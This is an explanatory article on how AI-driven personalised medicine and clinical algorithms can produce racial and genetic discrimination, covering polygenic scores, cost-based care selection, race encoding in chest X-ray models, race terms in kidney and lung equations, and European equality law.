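# Discrimination and eugenic misuse in AI-driven personalised medicine, and rights-based governance

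## How personalised medicine predicts, and what counts as discrimination

Personalised medicine, which many doctors call precision medicine, fits prevention or treatment to a person's predicted risk of disease or response to a drug. The older practice is to give the same drug to everyone with the same diagnosis, and the same screening test to everyone of the same age. *Human-Precision Medicine Interaction* (Sun, Tenesa and Vines, 2025) dates the field to about 1998, when the first application was approved in breast cancer, and its faster growth to the Precision Medicine Initiative, which the United States began in 2015.

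Choosing drugs is the part of personalised medicine closest to routine care. In the PROGRESS pilot, England's National Health Service (NHS) tested patients for genetic variants that affect how the body handles medicines. Bone (2026), in *Nine in ten patients had 'clinically relevant' genetic variation in pharmacogenomics pilot*, reported that 9.8 per cent of patients had a variant that warranted a warning to switch a prescribed medicine, and that one in four had a medicine changed after the test. A doctor can often see within weeks whether such a change has helped. Preventive medicine is harder because it tries to predict who will fall ill years from now and act while they are still well.

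### One prediction, from data to decision

Suppose a health service wants to know which women in their forties should start breast screening early. For each woman it has a genotype (the genetic variants she carries, read from saliva or blood), a health record and perhaps an earlier mammogram.

The model's developers first choose a label, the outcome the model should predict. Here it might be an entry for breast cancer in the national cancer registry within ten years. They then need records of people whose data and later outcomes are both known. A common source is a biobank, a store of samples, genetic data and health records that researchers may apply to use. UK Biobank, one of the best known, recruited about 500,000 volunteers. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until the predicted risks fit what happened to these people. The developers keep some people's data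 out of training and use it to test the model, because a model can fit its training data closely and still predict poorly for other people.

For a new patient, the finished model estimates a risk, such as a 3 per cent chance of breast cancer within ten years. The health service then sets a threshold for yearly scans. This woman would get them from now on if the threshold were 2.5 per cent, but would have to wait if it were 3.5 per cent. The choice of threshold depends on the price of scans, how much harm false alarms do, and how many missed cancers the service will accept.

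Setting the threshold is openly a policy decision, and so is choosing the label, though the label looks like a technical detail. A registry holds only cancers that a doctor has found, so a woman with cancer who never reached a doctor counts as healthy in the training data. The model therefore predicts diagnosed cancer, which is a proxy (a measured quantity that stands in for another) for having cancer.

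### The polygenic score

The genetic part of such a prediction is usually a polygenic score, a weighted sum of many genetic variants that estimates a person's inherited tendency to a disease or trait. Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, result from changes in a single gene, and testing for them gives a nearly yes-or-no answer. Most common diseases with a genetic component depend on many variants, each shifting the risk slightly.

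Researchers find these variants with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA and the recorded traits of large groups and picks out variants that are more common in people with the disease. Each variant receives a weight that reflects the strength of its association. Fritzsche, Akyüz and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical layering in AI-driven polygenic risk scores*, describe the classic score as a simple linear sum:

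S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

The count xᵢ is the number of copies of the risk version of variant i (the risk allele) that the person carries. It is 0, 1 or 2, because people inherit one version of the variant from each parent. The effect size βᵢ is the weight given to each copy. For a disease, it is normally the change in the logarithm of the odds, so with a weight of 0.30, each copy multiplies the odds by about 1.35. When researchers include very many variants, they shrink the weights towards zero to stop chance associations from distorting the sum.

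Three invented variants are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Variant | Effect size (β) | Copies in this person (x) | β × x | Average copies in the population | β × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | | **0.50** | | **0.26** |

The person scores 0.50 against an average of 0.26. If people inherit the three variants independently, about 85 per cent of the population scores lower. A real score adds up far more variants and its values follow a bell curve, but the person usually also receives the result as a percentile.

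### Relative risk, absolute risk and R squared

A percentile ranks a person's score against other people's but does not give their chance of falling ill. The gap between 0.50 and 0.26 is 0.24, so this person's odds of the disease are e^0.24, or about 1.27 times, those of someone with an average score. This is a relative measure, whereas absolute risk is the probability of getting the disease within a stated period. If someone with an average score has a 10 per cent lifetime risk, this person's risk is about 12.4 per cent. For a rare disease with an average risk of 0.1 per cent, the same score gives 0.127 per cent, fewer than three extra cases in 10,000 people. The result might be worth a doctor's time only for the common disease, although the 85th percentile may sound equally worrying for both.

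Very large relative risks also need converting into absolute risks. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, describe a UK Biobank participant whose earlier digestive diseases raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. If the usual rate at that age were 1 in 2,000 a year (a round figure for illustration), a 19-fold increase would bring it to just under 1 per cent. That could justify a scan, but about 99 of every 100 people with the same prediction would not get the cancer that year.

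R squared, or variance explained, measures how well a score accounts for the differences between people:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors ÷ variance of the trait)

An R² of 0 means that the score does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. A score with an R² of 0.10 leaves 90 per cent of the variance unexplained and shrinks the typical error for an individual by only about 5 per cent, since the square root of 0.90 is about 0.95. Such a score can still separate a high-risk tenth of the population from a low-risk tenth quite well on average, so it can be useful for planning a screening programme but poor at predicting what will happen to a particular patient.

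R squared is specific to a score, a population and a time, so it can change when diet, smoking or medical care changes, even if people's genes don't. The variation a score "explains" is a statistical association, and it may partly reflect family circumstances, which pass down the generations along with DNA. *Predicting* (2024), a joint study of this technology in British healthcare by the Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics, concluded that polygenic scores were reasonably accurate for populations and much less so for individuals. It added that smoking, obesity and deprivation may matter more than a person's DNA for most common diseases.

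### What AI adds

None of the arithmetic above needs AI. AI-powered genomic health prediction uses machine learning on genomic data to predict future disease or drug response, and one thing it changes is the kind of formula used. In a weighted sum, every copy of a variant adds the same amount whatever else is true of the person. A neural network, which passes its inputs through successive layers of calculation, can represent a variant that matters only in combination with another variant, or only in smokers. Fritzsche and colleagues cite work on breast cancer in which a deep neural network produced better scores than other methods. They also note that researchers can often build a linear score from published summary statistics, but need each individual's records to train a neural network, so the more flexible method exposes more sensitive data to more people.

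AI also widens the range of usable data. Language software can turn doctors' free-text notes into structured diagnoses, and image models can turn scans into measurements that can be analysed alongside genetic data. Conventional statistics can also combine sources. *Genetic and sociodemographic factors associated with trajectories of physical and mental health* (2026) combines a polygenic score with health records to model ten-year outcomes for 23,554 British Bangladeshi and Pakistani people, with the caution that a score derived largely from people of European ancestry may work poorly for them.

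The newest step is a single model that covers many diseases. Delphi-2M, built by Shmatko and colleagues, represents a life as a sequence of diagnoses and the ages at which they occurred, much as a chatbot's language model represents text as a sequence of word fragments. It uses the sequence so far to estimate the rates at which death and each of 1,256 diagnoses will follow. The team trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants, covering health records, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They used no genetic data but expect later versions to include it.

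Shmatko and colleagues measured Delphi-2M's accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a person who gets a disease above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among people of the same age and sex, the model averaged about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It reached 0.67 on the records of 1.93 million Danes, without retraining. It predicted diabetes less accurately than a single standard blood test. When the team used it to simulate people's futures from the age of 60, about 17 per cent of the diagnoses it generated for the first year were correct, against 12 to 13 per cent from age and sex alone. The range of diseases it covers is new, and makes it attractive to anyone who plans for large numbers of people. For one patient, it predicts only modestly better than her age and sex alone. The team warns against reading the learned patterns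 as causes, so a doctor cannot tell from a high predicted risk which treatment would lower it.

### Where such prediction is in use or planned

Clinical use lags well behind the research. *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj, 2025) reviewed 108 articles from 2019 to 2024 and found most applications still at the stage of proof of concept or decision support, where a clinician sees the output and makes the decision. Consumers can get polygenic scores without going through a clinic. Sun and colleagues describe the usual path, in which a person buys a saliva test from a company such as 23andMe and then uploads the genetic data to another firm for analysis, often without a counsellor.

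England has some of the most explicit public plans. The government's ten-year plan for the NHS, *Fit for the Future* (Department of Health and Social Care, July 2025), provides for a trial of integrated risk scores, which combine a polygenic score with other risk factors. In November 2025, the health minister Baroness Merron said in a written answer that the NHS would run the trial with the research programme Our Future Health in local health services, starting with cardiovascular disease (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Genomics*, 2025). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government launches NHS ten-year health plan* reported that the trial was intended to start in 2026 and might extend to diabetes, dementia, and breast, bowel and prostate cancer.

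In the next stage, pilots in pharmacogenomics, cardiovascular disease and other areas will reach all of England's regional care boards in phases from early 2027, according to *Genomic medicine pilot programmes to start from 'early 2027', says NHS England* (Bone, 2026). A separate study of preventive genome sequencing is expected to recruit its first participants from 2027 if it passes ethical review (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*).

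Genomics England's *Building the future of personalised, preventative care* describes the Generation Study, which is sequencing the genomes of 100,000 newborns, with their parents' consent, to look for more than 200 rare genetic conditions. BioNews' *NHS ten-year plan includes ambition to offer genome sequencing for all newborns* quotes the government's longer-term ambition to make sequencing at birth universal. A genome stored from birth could later yield polygenic scores for conditions that nobody had in mind when the parents consented.

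### Discrimination and eugenics in plain words

Discrimination concerns how people are treated, so a difference between two people's scores is not discrimination in itself. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, disability or, in some legal systems, genetic features.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a trait. A transplant clinic that refuses to assess a patient because she has Down's syndrome discriminates directly.

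Indirect discrimination, which lawyers in the United States call disparate impact, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage and whoever applies the rule cannot adequately justify it. It does not require intent. For example, a screening service that sends invitations only through a smartphone app applies the same rule to everyone, but will miss more blind and elderly patients than others. Most discrimination by medical algorithms is indirect, since few developers write a rule that names a group.

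Genetic discrimination means treating a person worse because of actual or presumed genetic features. A health insurer does this if it refuses to cover a healthy man because his father had Huntington's disease, even though the son has a 50% chance of not having inherited it. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics define it more widely, as any different treatment, and accept that some of it is desirable, such as earlier treatment for people at high risk. Even under the narrower definition, medical prioritisation can count as discrimination, because if a high genetic risk score brings one woman's scan forward, a low score may delay another's and leave her worse off. Whether that wrongs her depends on how accurate the score is and how much the delay harms her.

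Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who is born or who reproduces. A state hospital that sterilises a woman with epilepsy so that she cannot pass the condition on is practising eugenics, because it aims to change the make-up of a future population. A neurologist who treats her seizures is trying to improve the patient's health, so the treatment is not eugenics. People disagree about whether parents who choose among their own IVF embryos by polygenic score are practising eugenics.

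### Three routes to harm

The most familiar way these systems do harm is by predicting less accurately for some people than for others, often because the training data included too few people like them or recorded them badly. In the training data for Delphi-2M, for example, hospitals made 93 per cent of the septicaemia diagnoses, but some participants' hospital records are missing. The model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. Some of this difference may reflect real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think part of it comes from gaps in the data. If so, the model would underestimate the risk for patients whose hospital records are missing.

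A bad decision based on an accurate prediction can also cause harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics stress that even highly accurate systems with little bias could lead to discrimination. In one of their examples, public healthcare patients are told their risk scores, and those who later fall ill may come to seem less entitled to treatment, even if they lacked the money or time to change how they lived. Members of the public appear to object more to how the scores are used than to the scores themselves. Sun and colleagues surveyed 254 British respondents, who were broadly neutral about polygenic scores but negative about their use in insurance, education and dating.

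Developers do not always draw that line as sharply. Shmatko and colleagues name insurers among the possible users of models like theirs, and say that uses that inform healthcare provision need less regulation than treatment decisions. Lighter regulation is reasonable for forecasting how many dialysis places a region will need, but it is much harder to accept if an insurer uses the same model to set one customer's premium.

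Deliberate misuse is different because the purpose itself is wrong. Someone might obtain biobank data on a medical pretext and use them to argue for a hierarchy of races, or a government might use risk scores to discourage certain people from having children. This can do damage even when the science is poor, because a policy's backers can cite scores with almost no predictive value to lend authority to what they already wanted.

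Better training data can make predictions more accurate for groups that a score serves poorly. Bad decisions call for rules about who may use a score and for what, and misuse calls for access controls and penalties for breaking the terms of use. These remedies can conflict. Recruiting more people from a poorly predicted group gives its members more reliable warnings of disease, but it also helps an insurer that is free to use the score identify which of them to charge more.

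## How proxies for need and for race produce unequal care

More data from a neglected group makes a model better at predicting the label it is trained on. If that label understates how ill the group is, the extra data only make the model reproduce the error more precisely. In the best-documented case, US health systems used predicted spending to decide which patients needed extra care.

### When cost stands in for illness

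High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to select the patients who will gain most. Nobody can observe that gain in advance, so developers usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes of one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems were applying tools of this type to about 200 million people a year at the time.

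The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

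The tool predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Patients with similar costs differed in how sick they were because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

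Obermeyer and colleagues list several reasons why spending can fall short of need even among insured people. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Black patients at this hospital had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis, as would be expected if their illnesses often went untreated until they became severe.

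A moderate gap in spending can become a large gap in care. Suppose a programme has 200 places, and the 400 sickest patients are split evenly between two equally ill groups. Suppose also that the health system spends $4,000 a year per condition on patients in group A and $3,000 on patients in group B.

| Patients | Conditions each | Yearly cost each | Places if ranked by cost | Places if ranked by conditions |
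|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in group A | 5 | $20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 in group A | 4 | $16,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 in group B | 5 | $15,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 in group B | 4 | $12,000 | 0 | 0 |

A model that predicts cost perfectly gives every place to group A and excludes 100 people in group B who are sicker than half of those admitted. The spending gap is only 25 per cent, but a programme with a cut-off admits whoever ranks higher, however small the difference. The model needs no data on group membership, because last year's spending already differs between the groups. In a real population the groups overlap much more, so the exclusion is partial.

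### What changing the label achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the top-scoring 3 per cent of patients for each model.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
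| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also made the programme worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to health systems that use it partly to save money. The manufacturer's original choice to predict cost was therefore understandable, and much of the industry had made the same choice.

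The same study also reports a larger rise in the share of Black patients above the original tool's cut-off, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but this comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The rise measures the size of the original disparity, and no model the team trained came close to 46.5 per cent.

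The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias, so the finding does not depend on one hospital's practices. At equal scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the racial bias in the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled in the programme, against an expected 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent. The doctors saw each patient's records and still mostly followed the ranking, which weakens the common assurance that a clinician makes the final decision.

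A count of chronic conditions, like a cancer registry, misses illness that no doctor has diagnosed, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured. Neither label shows which patients would gain most from a nurse's attention, and some may be too sick for better coordination to help.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that a conventional validity test would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and passed the model. To catch the problem, a developer has to compare the score with another measure of health in each group. This need not take much data. The method for spotting the biased label in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) was tried on 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available.

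### Why more inputs can make a biased label worse

Sometimes no better label exists, and a developer has to work with the proxy. The usual advice is to give the model every available input, on the reasoning that it will ignore whatever does not help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this advice can fail. Let Y be true need, Y′ the proxy (here, spending), X the inputs already in the model and Z an input that the developer might add. If the model is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives more accurate predictions of need whenever

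E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] ≤ 0 < E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

or the same with the signs reversed. In words, among patients who look alike on everything else, Z goes with higher spending but not with greater need. Past spending is a plausible case. Take two women with identical diagnoses, one of whom lives beside a specialist clinic and spent twice as much last year. She will probably spend more next year too, but she is no sicker.

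Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all 150 inputs and the other using 128, without past spending, race, sex or age. The smaller model still predicted cost rather than need, but its selections were more accurate and fairer. At every programme size, it found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

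Developers can check the proof's condition directly only with data on true need, which they usually lack. When the error in a label is random and not tied to any group, the conventional advice holds and more inputs help. Developers therefore have to judge why the proxy differs from the outcome they care about.

### Race that survives its own deletion

The commercial tool was biased even though it never received race as an input. Computer scientists call the deletion of a sensitive input "fairness through unawareness". Its main flaw, as Kusner and Loftus explained in a 2020 article, is that most of the remaining data also reflect past discrimination, so a developer must either delete nearly everything or keep biased data. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

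Race is even harder to remove from medical images, because they have no race column to delete. Gichoya and colleagues, in *Reading Race* (2021), trained neural networks to predict patients' race from chest X-rays, mammograms, chest CT scans and X-rays of limbs and the neck. The networks did well on all of them, and also on images from other hospitals. The team could even detect race, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.90, in a network they had trained only to recognise the same patient across different X-rays.

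Models can identify race from chest X-rays, although radiologists cannot, and researchers have not traced the signal to any one feature. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review work in which a model identified race from only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. They also cite work that traces much of the signal to how staff take the X-ray, such as how they position the patient. Disease does not fully explain the signal, since *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) still detected demographic information when it compared only patients with the same diagnosis. These findings do not make race a biological category, because a network can pick up any difference in bodies, equipment or care that happens to go with the label "Black" in a particular hospital's files.

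### Whether models use what they can detect

A model could hold information about race without using it in diagnosis. The concern is that it might use race as a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the training data but has no medical basis. If Black patients in the training data are less often recorded as having a particular lung disease, the model might predict a lower risk for any image with features typical of Black patients' images.

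Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for signs of demographic shortcuts in 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They measured how well a simple classifier could predict age, sex and race from each model's internal representation, and how much more often the model missed illness in some groups than in others. Among models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, the correlation between the two measures was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. This is what one would expect if shortcuts were common, but a correlation across models cannot prove that the demographic signal caused the missed diagnoses.

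Later studies removed the signal directly. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at the same hospital. They could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but subtracting the part of the representation that linearly tracked race lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 0.0015 on the AUC scale. Removing the signal for heart failure lowered it by 0.018, twelve times as much. Differences in accuracy between racial groups averaged 0.069, and removing race and its associated heart conditions together did not narrow them. Those differences followed how common each finding was in each group.

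In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased linear traces of age, sex and race together from models tested on X-rays from Stanford. In one model, the excess rate at which patients under 40 with disease were called healthy fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change, and in another model the gap barely changed. Erasure lowered overall accuracy, measured by AUC, by 0.01 to 0.02.

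The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared how well the models ranked patients within each group. If a shortcut subtracts the same amount from every Black patient's score, the ranking among Black patients stays the same, but some who are ill fall below the threshold for follow-up. Only error rates at the threshold show this harm directly, and Askari and Golnari measured those. Both studies also removed only linear traces of race. After Kim and colleagues removed them, a small neural network could still detect race with an AUC of 0.91, so the models may have used race in ways that the test did not cover.

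Simple changes to X-ray images may make diagnosis slightly fairer across racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs. On images from another hospital, the AUC for detecting race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic accuracy hardly changed (0.742 to 0.738). The average difference in accuracy between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on those images, but rose slightly on images from the original hospital. Blacking out everything except the lungs hid race better but made diagnosis clearly worse. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports fairer results from altering images during training and testing to disguise demographic features.

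A fairness correction may also fail when the model is used at another hospital. Yang and colleagues could close gaps between groups at the hospital that supplied the training data with little loss of overall accuracy, although the predicted probabilities often became less reliable for some groups. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at others. In Boston, one model that had treated men and women equally at Stanford wrongly classified women as healthy more often than men, by 3.2 percentage points. On average, the models that encoded the least demographic information stayed fairest at new hospitals, which is the best argument so far for removing that information.

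The evidence for these gaps is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a leading chest X-ray model had larger gaps between demographic groups than board-certified radiologists did, and missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that the gap for Black patients tends to disappear after researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases. If so, the model may not be using race at all. That would affect how to fix the gap, but it would not reduce the harm to Black patients whose disease the model misses.

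### Proxies that work because they are accurate

In the cost case, bias came from a mistaken measure, and a better measure reduced it. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz described a different problem in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They use the term "proxy discrimination" only for a neutral-looking practice that is useful to whoever adopts it at least partly because it tracks a protected trait. People once did this deliberately, as when lenders refused mortgages in certain neighbourhoods to avoid Black borrowers. Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI will do it without anyone intending it.

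Their argument begins with a law that forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome of interest. The developer deletes the trait, but nothing else in the data supplies the same information more directly. Because training reduces prediction error, the model gives weight to whatever combination of permitted inputs best reconstructs the deleted trait. Adding more data improves the reconstruction.

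A model can infer genetic information from other medical records. Suppose that 1 in 300 women carries a harmful BRCA variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, and that the law bars a company from using genetic test results. Doctors often offer carriers breast MRI scans from a young age. If 60 per cent of carriers but only 0.2 per cent of other women have had such a scan by 35 (invented figures), then among 300,000 women, 600 carriers and 598 others have had one. A woman who has had a scan therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being a carrier, compared with 0.3 per cent for women overall. A model trained on appointment records would learn to treat the scan as a sign of higher risk, even without any genetic data.

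Correcting the label does not help here, because the prediction is right. A health service could use the inference to remind the woman about her next scan, while an insurer could use it to get round a ban on genetic data. Prince and Schwarcz discuss several remedies, including a list of permitted inputs and the disclosure of data on protected groups. In a statistical remedy they discuss, the developer includes the protected trait during training, so that the other inputs do not absorb its effect, and then gives everyone the same value for that trait when the model makes predictions. This deliberately makes the model less accurate, and it requires the developer to collect information that the law treats as sensitive.

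Unlike a BRCA variant, which causes disease, race mostly predicts disease because it correlates with income, pollution, how doctors treat patients and, loosely, genetic ancestry. Yet for decades, some medical formulas included race as if it were a measurement of the body.

### The race term in kidney equations

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. A widely used 2009 equation estimated GFR from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Researchers often attributed this to greater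 muscle mass, but the equation did not include any measurement of muscle.

The multiplier had its most serious effect at fixed thresholds. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20, or when dialysis begins. If a White patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine and an unadjusted estimate of 18, the White patient qualifies, but the multiplier raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, which is too high to qualify. The same happened to any Black patient with an unadjusted estimate between about 17.3 and 20, a range that can take years to cross when the kidneys are failing slowly.

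*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes the same concern in Britain, where an ethnicity factor could affect referral to specialists and eligibility for transplants. In 2021, NICE, England's clinical guideline body, stopped recommending the factor. That year, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published replacement equations that omit race in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, and American kidney specialists adopted them.

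The US transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023 it also required them to find Black patients already on the waiting list who would have qualified earlier without the race multiplier, and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time. Because waiting time counts heavily in who receives a kidney, the policy restored some of the priority these patients had lost, which institutions rarely do after a formula has disadvantaged people. The policy could not help patients who had died or become too ill for surgery in the meantime.

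Removing race from the equation for estimating kidney function did not eliminate the error. Inker and colleagues compared the estimates with directly measured filtration rates. In Black participants, the old equation overestimated the rate by a median of 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m², and the new one underestimated it by 3.6. In everyone else, the old equation overestimated it by 0.5 and the new one by 3.9. Deleting the race multiplier from the old equation without refitting the rest would have made the estimates for Black participants too low by 7.1.

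An estimate of kidney function that is too low leads to earlier referral and transplant listing, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a dose of chemotherapy or withhold a diabetes drug. The better solution was to measure cystatin C as well, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. An equation that used both substances without race was more accurate and left smaller differences between the groups. Measuring cystatin C requires an additional blood test, which costs money and is not available everywhere.

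### The race term in lung function tests

A lung function test compares the air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many laboratories used to set this expected volume lower for Black and Asian patients. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres under a general formula and 3.5 litres under a formula for Black patients. A Black man who blows out 3.0 litres reaches 75 per cent of the higher figure and 86 per cent of the lower. If the clinic regards anything under 80 per cent as abnormal, the race-specific formula makes his lungs look healthy.

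The data showed a difference in average lung volumes between racial groups, but its causes were not clear. Poor nutrition in childhood, polluted air and hazardous work all reduce lung capacity, and a formula that treats their effects as normal for a race hides the damage. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single formula for everyone.

Diao, He and colleagues estimated in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024) that removing race from the equations could reclassify 12.5 million people in the United States as having or not having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141 per cent among Black people and fall by 69 per cent among White people. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year, and those to White veterans could fall by $0.5 billion. The same test result that qualifies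 one person for compensation can disqualify another from work, so some Black applicants would lose access to jobs that require healthy lungs. The equations with and without race predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well, so accuracy did not favour keeping race.

### The case for keeping race

Some researchers think medicine has become too quick to remove race from its predictions. The economist Charles Manski, whom Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite as a leading proponent of using all available information, argues that a predictor does not have to be a cause. If race improves a forecast, using it may lead to better treatment for the patient, whatever the reason for the association.

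In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues examined models that predict whether bowel cancer will return after treatment. Among patients whose cancer returned, the model without race and ethnicity had wrongly classed 12.0 per cent of Hispanic patients as low-risk, compared with 3.1 per cent of White patients. Including race and ethnicity narrowed the gap. Hispanic patients assessed by the model without them were therefore more likely to miss follow-up scans that might have caught a recurrence.

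Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost label, has also defended using race as an input in some cases, in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), written with Anna Zink and Emma Pierson. A family history of bowel cancer is a strong warning sign, but family medical histories are often less complete for Black patients, so a record of "no family history" is less reassuring for them. A formula that ignores race gives that record the same weight for everyone. In a study population that was mostly Black, adding race raised the proportion of Black people among the tenth with the highest predicted risk from about 66 to 74 per cent, which would have put more of them forward for screening.

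Leaving race out does not guarantee equal accuracy either. SCORE2, the standard European calculator for heart disease risk, does not use ethnicity, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites Dutch research in which the calculator performed worse for people of non-Dutch origin.

There are good replies to the general argument, though not to every example. Manski assumes that the label measures what the doctor cares about. In the cost model, adding race would have lowered Black patients' scores, because they cost less at the same level of illness. Cancer recurrence is a much sounder label than spending, so the bowel cancer results are harder to dismiss. Even so, doctors can miss a recurrence in patients they rarely see.

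Race may also predict differently from one place to another. Yang and colleagues observe that race often affects disease through social conditions that vary by region and period. A race multiplier derived from American volunteers may have little relevance to a patient of Nigerian descent in Leeds. Using one also requires the laboratory to decide whether someone with one Black parent is Black. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) gives skin pigmentation in melanoma as an example of a medically relevant trait. A clinic can look at a patient's skin instead of inferring its pigmentation from a racial category.

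The strongest examples for and against including race in medical algorithms use it for different purposes. The kidney and lung formulas used race in place of a measurement that doctors could make directly, or to explain away damage that they should have investigated. The family history model used it to adjust for an unreliable input, which directed more care to the group with worse records. Completing the records would be better, but until that happens, removing race from the model would leave high-risk Black patients without a screening invitation.

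### Race as an input under European law

European Union law is stricter about race than about most other traits. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. It allows exceptions for certain job requirements and for positive action to make up for disadvantage, but it has no general exception for statistically accurate practices. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also rules out any general justification for direct race discrimination.

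A kidney equation with a race multiplier is therefore open to legal challenge. The Black patient whose estimate is 20.9 can point to a White patient with the same creatinine, age and sex who qualifies for referral. A hospital would probably answer that the two are not in a comparable situation, because the same creatinine level reflects different kidney function, on average, in Black and White patients. The court would then have to decide whether a racial group's average can make two individuals' situations legally different. A race term that brings forward a patient's cancer screening is easier to defend, since that patient is not treated less favourably. However, someone of another race who waits longer as a result might complain.

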